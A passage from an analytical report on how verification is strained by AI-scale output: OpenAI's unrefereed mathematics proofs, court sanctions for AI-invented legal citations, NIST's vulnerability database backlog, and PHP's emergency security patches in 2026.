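| Total hours | 4,000 | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Working years | 2.2 | 8.9 | 44.4 |

In the first case, one reader follows only the key steps and looks for a fatal flaw. In the second, a specialist spends a working week on the whole argument. In the third, most of the papers are long or unfamiliar enough to need two people for two and a half weeks each.

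OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results. The middle estimate for checking is 14 times as long, even though it leaves out the papers with Lean code. Computing hours and expert hours are not really comparable, and the 1,100 may exclude failed attempts. But OpenAI can buy more computing much faster than mathematics departments can train specialists.

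Total hours also understate the difficulty, because referees are not interchangeable. An expert on graph colouring may be unable to judge a paper on abelian eightfolds. For some of the papers, there may be only a few dozen qualified referees, who already have students, classes and their own research.

Formalization could greatly reduce the work. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, and Taylor reports that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean. If all 400 manuscripts had Lean proofs and comparing each formal statement with its paper took three hours on average, the work would take 1,200 hours instead of 16,000. Three hours may be too low where Mathlib lacks the definitions.

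In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven mathematicians who work with Lean support large-scale formalization but advise against rushing it (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026). They warn that doing it badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. Here, 400 hurried formalizations with unreliable definitions would leave reviewers with a different backlog, made up of definitions to check.

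### Who should find the errors

OpenAI responded well once it knew about the sign error. It withdrew the papers within a day, explained the flaw publicly and dealt with the two dependent papers at the same time. Journals usually take far longer, though OpenAI did not have to wait for outside authors or universities to reply. A spokesperson quoted by 金融界 said the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians and regards revision as a normal part of research.

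Critics object to how much work OpenAI left for others. On October 7, a campaign group of professional mathematicians said nobody in the field had asked for this work, and called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power rather than scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the statement. Constantin also reports that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the results.

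Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On September 29, the group published guidelines asking AI companies to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models. It warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

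OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published estimates of the computing it had used, the number of problems it had attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But the model is private, so outside readers looking for errors cannot ask it to explain an unclear step or to search its own proofs for mistakes. OpenAI says it is working towards a responsible release.

Both the praise and the criticism seem fair, because they concern different stages of correction. OpenAI acted quickly on a known error, but it published hundreds of proofs that it knew might contain others, and people it does not pay will do much of the work of finding them. The company plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major results produced by AI, but its announcement does not mention paying anyone to referee the papers.

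OpenAI could afford to audit a random sample of the manuscripts. At 40 hours per paper, auditing 50 would take 2,000 hours, which would cost $300,000 if OpenAI paid specialists $150 an hour.

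## Court sanctions for invented citations

In most lawsuits, each side pays a lawyer to look for mistakes in the other's arguments. Court filings are usually public, and a legal citation gives an earlier case's name and the volume and page where it begins, so anyone with a good legal database can check it. Courts should therefore catch more invented citations than journals do, and they can punish the people who file them.

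### From brief to penalty

The first widely reported case was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Elrod (2026), a federal appeals judge writing in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the plaintiff's AI-written brief cited seven cases that did not exist. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, named a real judge as a member of the court that had supposedly decided it. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, according to the website Humanoid Liability, and the court looked into them. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

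Courts still follow much the same procedure. Once someone questions a citation, the judge issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The lawyer answers in writing and sometimes at a hearing, and then the judge decides.

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit described in unusual detail how invented citations went unnoticed and were then found. Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, filed a brief for a family seeking asylum. It cited two cases that never existed, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed invented quotations to two real decisions. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their answer. Both sides then asked the court to decide the appeal without a hearing, but the judges refused. Sethi's colleague William Rounds discovered the fake cases while preparing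 to argue. If the judges had agreed, perhaps nobody would have looked them up.

Sethi told the court that the two citations were typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, but those cases largely did not support his points. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. He also revealed that the brief's author was not yet a licensed lawyer and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited.

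The court then ordered both men to show cause. It had found more errors in their reply brief and five citations of nonexistent cases in two of Sethi's other appeals, one of which cited "Eduardo v. Garland" again. Both lawyers now admitted that AI was probably responsible. On June 3, 2026, more than seven months after the hearing, the court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months (Toohey, *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*). The family had won its appeal the previous November.

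Finding the errors can take judges a lot of work. In the Fletcher case, Elrod and two colleagues listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements from one reply brief. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, blamed summaries on public legal websites. On three of those sites, the judges checked the summaries of every case she had cited and found none of the faulty text. They fined her $2,500, which seems unlikely to cover the cost of their time.

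### How invented citations get through

Lawyers who find an opponent's fake citations sometimes get paid for it. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a similar award in New York. People who find errors in journals or newspapers rarely have this incentive.

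Opposing lawyers sometimes miss obvious fakes. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal, they learned of the invented citations only after the court ordered an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Opposing lawyers are an even weaker safeguard when both sides rely on AI. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, each side cited cases that AI had invented. The law firm Steptoe reports that the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

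People who represent themselves often have neither the training nor the database access to check an opponent's citations. If both parties lack lawyers, or nobody contests a motion, the judge and clerks may be the only people able to notice a fake. Even an experienced judge can be fooled. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of a California lawsuit, found a brief persuasive and almost put its invented citations into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025).

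Experts disagree about how often courts miss invented citations. One told Ars Technica that many US courts were "frighteningly likely" to overlook AI errors. Peter Henderson, who runs a Princeton research group on law and AI, expected only a few invented citations to slip through, because opponents generally flag them (Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). His reasoning applies best to cases with a lawyer on each side.

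Misdescribed cases are harder to catch than invented ones because the citation leads to a real decision, which someone has to read to see that it doesn't support the argument. The Ninth Circuit warned that such errors may do more damage in the long run, and that some are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning. They also take work to correct properly. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist and removed the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

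Software could help with both kinds of error. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and tested how well AI systems could find them. OpenAI's GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of wrong page references, and only 40.8% of its flags were correct. A system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer of the errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

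Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the free case-law database that the systems used. The database lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as fake. A court clerk who relied on such a tool would still have to look up every flagged case in a more complete database, usually a commercial one.

### What the case counts include

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains the most widely used list of these incidents. It had 149 entries in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The total was about 712 at the end of that year and 2,184 by October 10, 2026. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers, by Vaquill's count.

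Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. A few entries involve alleged but unconfirmed AI use. The list includes warnings as well as penalties. Each decision normally gets one entry, however many citations it concerns. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI errors in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*, while many other decisions on the list concern a single invented case.

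The list also omits anything that courts never noticed or never discussed in a decision that someone could find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material, and …* (2025) points out that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the main legal databases. Yet about 720 of Charlotin's 1,058 US entries in early June 2026 came from federal courts, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The list is therefore probably missing many cases from state trial courts.

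Late additions make the trend harder to read. Each entry carries the date of the decision, but Charlotin can add it only once he or a contributor finds it, so the latest months are always incomplete. On February 18, 2026, Elrod counted 239 US entries involving lawyers. The October list has 225 from 2023 to 2025, and if its 361 entries from 2026 are spread evenly over the year, about 60 more date from before Elrod's count. By this rough estimate, about 45 decisions made before her count were added after it, although the two counts may define lawyers differently.

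The list grew faster during 2025 but did not keep accelerating in 2026, despite many reports of acceleration. It gained an average of 2.8 entries a day between June and late December 2025, and 5.2 a day from then until October 2026, but Charlotin was already adding five or six a day by December. The number of US entries grew by a little over three a day throughout the summer and early autumn of 2026.

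Courts may be issuing these decisions at a steadier rate, or Charlotin may have reached the limit of what he can process. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". If he has reached that limit, the list is no longer a good measure of growth, because its pace depends partly on how much time he has.

Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions published between January 2024 and March 10, 2026. Seven of the decisions were published in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a pace of about 125 a year. In 54 of the decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without naming them, so the 211 come from the other 57, an average of 3.7 each. If the 54 averaged the same, the total for all 111 decisions would be about 410.

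Zheng searched for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify a case, so his study has the same blind spot as Charlotin's list. He is also developing a citation checker, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem. But his figures come from public decisions that others can check.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of a random sample of court filings. The legal software company Filevine re-examined 68 filings that courts had already criticised or punished, and its program verified 61.8% of their 2,073 citations (Filevine). That result is weak evidence about ordinary filings. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings, which gives a tiny rate, but notes that the count includes only errors that someone caught.

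An audit would be feasible. Liu and colleagues took their excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. While checking for planted errors, their system also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes that people had made. Researchers could run a similar check on randomly chosen briefs from 2026, have a person verify every flag, and compare the results with those from the older briefs.

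### Who gets caught

Most of the lawyers who get caught work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's list. Half of the 129 firms involved had only one lawyer, and another 39.5% had between two and 25. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

These shares could reflect how lawyers work or how closely opponents read their filings. A lawyer without junior staff has less help checking citations. But a small firm may also face a large one that can afford to check every footnote, while the large firm's own errors go unnoticed. Pfefferkorn's data can't separate the two explanations because they don't include lawyers whose mistakes nobody caught.

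Buying a specialist research tool does not remove the risk. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main legal publishers, and found errors in 17% to 33% of their answers. The products have changed since, so those results are now mainly of historical interest. But in April 2026 a lawyer before another federal appeals court admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel for a faulty filing.

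The risk of invented citations may not fall steadily as chatbots improve. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT. Early models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate was down to 1.23% for an August 2024 model, but it was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The study did not cover the models released in 2026.

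### Do penalties deter?

Most penalties are small. Among the 587 US decisions involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 (27%) with a payment, which could be a fine, an opponent's legal fees or both. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case. If half of all lawyers who filed invented citations got caught, which is probably generous, the typical expected payment would be

*0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000 ≈ $400*

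Many lawyers charge more than that for two hours' work. The calculation understates the average cost because a few awards are very large, and it leaves out suspension and damage to reputation. But the money alone gives a busy lawyer little reason to spend a day checking citations.

The share of decisions that include a penalty has also fallen. The table uses US figures from Langham (2026), *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*.

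| | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 524 | 668 |
| Involving self-represented people | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Involving lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| With a fine | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of decisions with a fine fell by half in these figures, which is evidence against Langham's conclusion that courts are losing patience and giving fewer warnings. The share of self-represented people rose slightly, but far too little to explain the drop. Some of the 2026 entries are orders to show cause that may still end in a fine. Judges may also be handling more minor cases with a quick warning, which would be sensible if they have too many to investigate fully.

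Some lawyers repeat the mistake even after a court has caught them. Pfefferkorn found five who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, including one with four cases in 30 days. In a libel suit against Mike Lindell, the founder of My Pillow, the court said its earlier sanctions had "little, if any, remedial impact" (Reason's *AI in Court*). Another lawyer, in Louisiana, learned from a clerk that a draft contained invented quotations, asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*.

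Invented citations can become more numerous even when penalties deter some of them, because lawyers are also using AI more. Suppose people file 1,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 100 of them contain an invented citation. If AI use then triples and penalties halve the error rate, there will be 150 faulty documents, compared with 300 without the penalties. Robert Freund, a lawyer who publicises such cases, is therefore wrong to infer from the continuing problem that penalties don't deter (Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*).

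Comparing lawyers with self-represented people offers a better, though still imperfect, test. Lawyers risk their licences as well as fines, so if professional penalties worked well, cases involving lawyers should have grown more slowly. At the pace of the first seven months, 2026 would have about 2.2 times as many cases involving lawyers as 2025, and about 2.3 times as many involving self-represented people. The small gap suggests that penalties aimed at lawyers have had little additional effect, unless lawyers have taken up AI much faster than everyone else.

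Penalties might fail because a fine discourages people from doing something they know is wrong, and many who file invented citations believe the citations are real. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, described by Scientific American, feedback and cash rewards for correct answers made participants less likely to accept faulty AI output, but they still accepted some of it.

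Sanctions may be more useful for getting lawyers to admit errors quickly. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the problem faced serious consequences much less often. Those who admitted errors may have made smaller ones, so candour may not account for the whole difference. But the Ninth Circuit said it might have imposed a lighter penalty on Sethi and Rounds if they had disclosed in their first correction that AI was used.

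Sanctions can harm clients more than the lawyers who made the mistake. In April 2026 a family lost a trust dispute when the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed its appeal because the family's lawyer had cited nonexistent cases, according to Fortune (2026). The court can justify the dismissal as protecting its procedures, but the family presumably had no way of knowing the citations were false.

### Errors in judges' own orders

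An invented citation does more harm once it enters a judge's order, because the parties have to obey the order and later courts may rely on it. In 2025, US senator Chuck Grassley criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. Julien Neals had withdrawn his CorMedix opinion, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi had replaced an order that a law clerk drafted with the help of an AI tool.

Cases attributed to judges remain rare in Charlotin's list. Langham found four US entries from 2025 and another four by late July 2026. More may follow, since a Northwestern University study cited by ComplexDiscovery (2026) found that over 60% of federal judges use AI in their work. Errors by judges may also be harder to detect. The losing party has a strong reason to check the ruling but may not be able to afford an appeal, and the winner has little reason to complain.

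Legal databases can spread a false case even after a judge has exposed it. Castel's ruling in Mata included the text of the invented Varghese decision as an attachment, which he marked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, initially imported the text and turned its citations into links. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer, according to the UNC Law Library.

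Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice at the top of any decision that discusses invented authorities, and try not to link the false citations to real cases. This seems to work. By June 2026, other courts had cited Mata more than 260 times, but only one had cited Varghese, in the Fletcher ruling about the dangers of AI. Journals have had much less success in stopping people from citing retracted articles. The two services have an advantage because most US lawyers search through one of them, so a warning there reaches much of its intended audience.

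### Rules that require checking

Some courts have begun asking for assurances before accepting a filing. The Fifth Circuit, Elrod's court, considered requiring everyone who files to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal in 2024. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

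Florida's Supreme Court took a broader approach in late May 2026, amending its rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The rule avoids arguments about which software counts as AI. It also covers mistakes in real citations, although a filer could comply and still misinterpret a case. There are no published results yet on whether the rule has reduced errors.

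Ontario has a similar requirement, and Canada's Federal Court asks parties to disclose their use of AI. Zheng objects that people representing themselves will sign a certificate in good faith because they don't know that AI invents cases. They were responsible in 87 of the 111 decisions in his data. A certificate should work better for lawyers, who have the means to check and can't easily plead ignorance after signing.

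Courts could also check citations when a document arrives, as some journals now do with submitted manuscripts. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest automated screening at or before filing, along with free public access to all legal opinions. Public access would especially help people who represent themselves, since a warning to check citations is of little use if the cases are behind a paywall.

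## The US vulnerability database stops analysing most entries

Journals and courts miss many errors because nobody looks for them. In software, people now find and publish security faults faster than the US government can describe them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which security teams in government and industry use to decide which faults to deal with first. On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in it.

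### How a fault gets an entry

A publicly known security fault normally has a number from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The non-profit MITRE launched the program in 1999 with federal sponsorship, according to MeriTalk, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA oversees it. More than 460 organisations can issue the numbers, many of them software makers that number the faults in their own products.

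The organisation that issues a number also publishes a short record of the fault. CVE-2026-4747, for example, is the number for a memory error in the operating system FreeBSD. Anthropic, whose models found the error, says it lets attackers run their own code on a computer without logging in.

NIST's database imports each new record within about an hour, as Poireault (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. In a step NIST calls enrichment, analysts then add a severity score from 0 to 10, a list of affected products in a standard format, and a code for the type of flaw.

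Enrichment affects who hears about a fault and how quickly they act. A large organisation may run thousands of programs, so its security team uses software to match NIST's product lists against an inventory of its installed programs. The team can then start with the faults that have the highest severity scores. Bos (2026) notes in *Two Months In* that companies selling cloud services to federal agencies must use NIST's severity score under a government programme called FedRAMP.

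### How the backlog began

NIST's analysts are contractors, and the agency first fell behind because it didn't have a new contractor ready in time, despite two years' notice, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. CISA also stopped contributing money in 2024, and NIST was slow to replace the funding. The database was short of staff until late November of that year.

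The backlog had passed 27,000 entries by the end of 2025, up from around 13,000 at some point in 2024. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* dates the earlier figure to February, while Help Net Security's account puts it later. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had neither cleared the backlog nor kept pace with new submissions.

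NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). But submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST also says submissions increased 263% between 2020 and 2025. This may be a mistake, because the CVE list gained about 18,000 entries in 2020 and 48,000 in 2025. The second number is 263% of the first, which is an increase of 163%.

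The backlog grows each year by the number of new entries minus the number that NIST analyses.

| | New entries | Analysed | Added to backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 |
| 2025 | 48,000 | 42,000 | 6,000 |
| 2026, as first forecast | 59,000 | 42,000 | 17,000 |
| 2026, entries up to November 14 | 98,000 | 42,000 | 56,000 |

The new entries for 2024 and 2025 are rounded from figures by the security company Trend Micro (2026). The 18,000 analysed in 2024 follows from Bos's calculation that output rose by 130% the next year. The first two rows together add 28,000 entries, close to the inspector general's figure for the actual backlog.

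Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the number of entries in 2026. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had expected about 59,000. In June, *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026) raised FIRST's projection to about 66,000. By September another forecast was 96,000, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026). The actual number passed 96,000 in mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a count of 100,222 on November 13, by the security company VulnCheck, and another count of 97,664 a day later.

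The last two rows of the table assume that NIST's output stays at its 2025 level and that every entry takes the same amount of work. NIST could exceed that level, since it raised its output sharply in 2025 and has since dropped some duplicate work. The last row also compares a full year of analysis with ten and a half months of entries, so the gap will be wider by the end of December. The gap is the shortfall from analysing every entry, which NIST stopped aiming to do in April.

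### What NIST decided

Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a security conference on the day of the announcement that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

NIST now gives priority to faults that CISA lists as known to have been exploited, faults in software the federal government uses, and faults in critical software, an official category that includes operating systems and web browsers. It still lists all other faults but labels them "not scheduled" for immediate analysis. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular entry, and it will do so if it has the resources.

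NIST also no longer routinely gives an entry its own severity score when the organisation that issued the entry's number has already supplied one. If an entry changes after enrichment, NIST reanalyses it only when it knows that the change materially affects its analysis.

NIST moved backlogged entries from before March 1, 2026 into the "not scheduled" category. None of them were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, because NIST had always analysed those first.

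NIST's public dashboard has caused some confusion about how many entries this left unanalysed. In a highly critical blog post, *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) recorded 123,755 "not scheduled" entries on April 15, over a third of all those published since 1999. By May 7 the number had fallen to 46,788, and Jericho could find no explanation. NIST's announcement probably explains the drop. NIST said that staff would move a large group of older entries into a different category in batches. Staff had analysed these entries before somebody modified them. The count fell in four steps of between 18,000 and 20,000, which is consistent with moving entries in batches. The lower number is therefore a better guide to how many entries NIST had left unanalysed.

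### The first two months

Bos followed the entries published between April 15 and June 15, 2026.

| | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13,441 | 100% |
| Chosen for analysis | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Chosen but still waiting | 1,583 | 12% |
| Not scheduled | 5,099 | 38% |

NIST therefore still analysed about half of the new entries that spring. It analysed about 3,400 a month, close to its 2025 average of 3,500, though analysts may also have worked on older entries that Bos didn't count.

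The number of new entries has since risen well beyond that. Google's security researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed faults in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). If NIST kept to its spring pace, it analysed only about a third of August's entries.

For the entries that NIST did analyse, the median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to under four in May and under two in June. But the median leaves out entries that are still waiting. NIST gave its own severity score to only 2,645 of the new entries, or 20%, presumably because other organisations had already scored many of the rest. Bos works for a company that sells a substitute for NIST's data, so he has an interest in pointing out the gaps.

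### Why there are so many more entries

Some of the growth is unrelated to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions the steady expansion of software, more security advisories on GitHub, and organisations clearing their own backlogs of unpublished faults. The number of organisations that can issue CVE numbers also rose, from just over 400 in 2024 to more than 460 a year later, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA: CVE Program to Focus on Vulnerability Data Quality* (2025). According to the website Zero Day Clock, published entries rose partly for this reason, while lists of exploited faults did not.

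These causes were already present in 2025, when the number of entries grew by about 20%. If it had grown by 20% again, there would have been about 50,000 entries by mid-November 2026. There were nearly twice as many, so something else must have changed.

AI is the most likely explanation for the rise in reported faults. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted serious faults published by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. Before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the monthly record was about 490. The monthly total reached around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. New numbering organisations can't account for this increase, because Epoch AI counted the same 21 throughout. It cautions that more people may also have been looking for faults, though AI is presumably one reason they were looking.

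It is much harder to say how many entries AI accounts for. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that most of what his company sees comes from AI-assisted discovery. But VulnCheck could attribute only 442 entries to Anthropic by November 9, less than half a percent of the year's total. Anthropic's own tally, which covers only open-source software, was 230 a week earlier. Many other researchers and companies use AI tools, and entries need not include how the fault was found.

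The 48,000 or so entries above the earlier trend don't show how many faults AI found. The number could be higher, because AI may have found some faults that people would otherwise have found themselves. But Google's researchers say many of this year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, so a few intensive searches could have had a large effect on the total.

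### The case for analysing fewer entries

Attackers never use most faults. Miravi reports in *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* that VulnCheck found attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 faults published that year, about 1%. For 2026, Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's figure as 1,363, about 1.4% of the total, and says the share has been stable. The two numbers may use different definitions, but both suggest that NIST would spend nearly all its time on faults that attackers never use if it treated every fault alike.

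The extra faults also don't seem to have led to many more quick attacks. The Next Web reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 faults within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Trend Micro reports that the share of entries rated critical has roughly halved.

Severity scores may also be less useful than they once were. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should set priorities based on exploitation, the exposure of their own systems and the likely damage to the business. In June 2026, CISA told federal agencies to ask four questions, none of which requires a severity score from NIST: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the fault, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them.

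### The case against

The low exploitation rate is reassuring only if NIST can predict which 1% of faults will be exploited. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact faults. A fault in a program used by hospitals or small businesses, but not by the federal government, could do serious damage without qualifying for analysis.

An entry moves up the queue if attackers exploit the fault and CISA adds it to its list, but this comes too late for the first victims. VulnCheck's median interval between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen. Some attacks come much sooner. Google's researchers saw attackers use a fault in BeyondTrust software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it by the end of the first week.

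Missing product lists are probably a bigger problem than missing scores. If a security team's software searches only for product names in NIST's format, an entry without those names may never produce an alert, even though the fault is public and a patch exists. Asking NIST to analyse the entry is little help, because the team would first have to know that the fault affects its systems.

Severity scores from other sources are less consistent. Bos points out that the organisations that issue CVE numbers vary in expertise and bias. A software maker that scores a fault in its own product has a reason to understate its severity, and NIST used to provide an independent second opinion.

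CISA wants the issuing organisations to supply better information from the start. In September 2026 it proposed measuring how many CVE records meet defined quality standards and how often they need correcting after publication. Mascellino notes that CISA set no targets or deadlines.

NIST is considering more automation, and in August it asked the public for ideas about using AI. AI seems well suited to much of this work, which is largely turning written descriptions into standard codes. But someone would still have to check a sample of the results, since a wrong product list can hide a fault from a security team as effectively as a missing one.

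## Emergency software patches

A severity score can help a security team choose which fault to deal with first, but somebody still has to write a patch and every user has to install it. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, had to release a patch in a hurry because news had leaked of two faults that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

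### From private report to installation

Normally, someone reports a security fault privately, the maintainers confirm it, write a fix and release a new version, and users install it.

curl is a free program for transferring data, and phones, cars, televisions and online services contain roughly 30 billion copies of it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and is still a lead developer, described how it handles security reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Someone on the seven-person security team usually answered a report within an hour. The team then took anywhere from hours to several days to decide whether the report described a real security problem. If it did, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, which also helped them check that they had understood the fault.

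The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends adding the fix to the code, releasing the new version, publishing a security advisory and only then announcing it. The foundation pays some of PHP's developers.

AI mainly speeds up the first three steps. It can find a fault, write the report and often suggest a patch. It can also help confirm reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes how PHP's team uses a restricted OpenAI tool to test whether a reported fault does the claimed harm, and to group reports that share a cause. A person still decides every case, sets the severity, and writes or reviews every patch.

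Release and installation depend more on other people's schedules. Some projects rely on GitHub to issue the CVE number for a fault, and Daubois says GitHub now takes weeks to review some requests. PHP avoids that queue by issuing its own numbers. After the release, the owner of each system has to check whether it runs the faulty version and, if so, update it.

### A fault PHP had known about since 2024

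The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the two faults back to 2024. The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP that year, and a developer fixing one of the problems it found noticed signs of a deeper one in how PHP manages memory, but nobody could show a practical way to exploit it.

The security team considered several repairs. Each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to disrupt servers, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus, had few members who knew that part of the code well, and feared choosing the wrong repair. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team has begun moving towards majority decisions.

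AI-assisted audits ended the delay by showing how dangerous the fault was. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the fault to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later reported more ways to exploit it.

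The repair then became the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked on it around the clock and through weekends. The fix came out 71 days after the August reports, within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow. A person had already noticed the fault, so AI helped less with detecting it than with making it more likely that someone would act on it.

### The leak

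The team had planned to release the fixes on October 22. At around 15:00 UTC on October 20, the CVE numbers of the two faults began circulating online, and PHP announced an emergency release for the following day.

That left system owners with a warning but no patch. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, could offer little beyond the severity scores of 9.2 out of 10. It advised owners to prepare to patch immediately or consider disconnecting public-facing applications until they could. Rijo's *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners to take unpatched systems offline.

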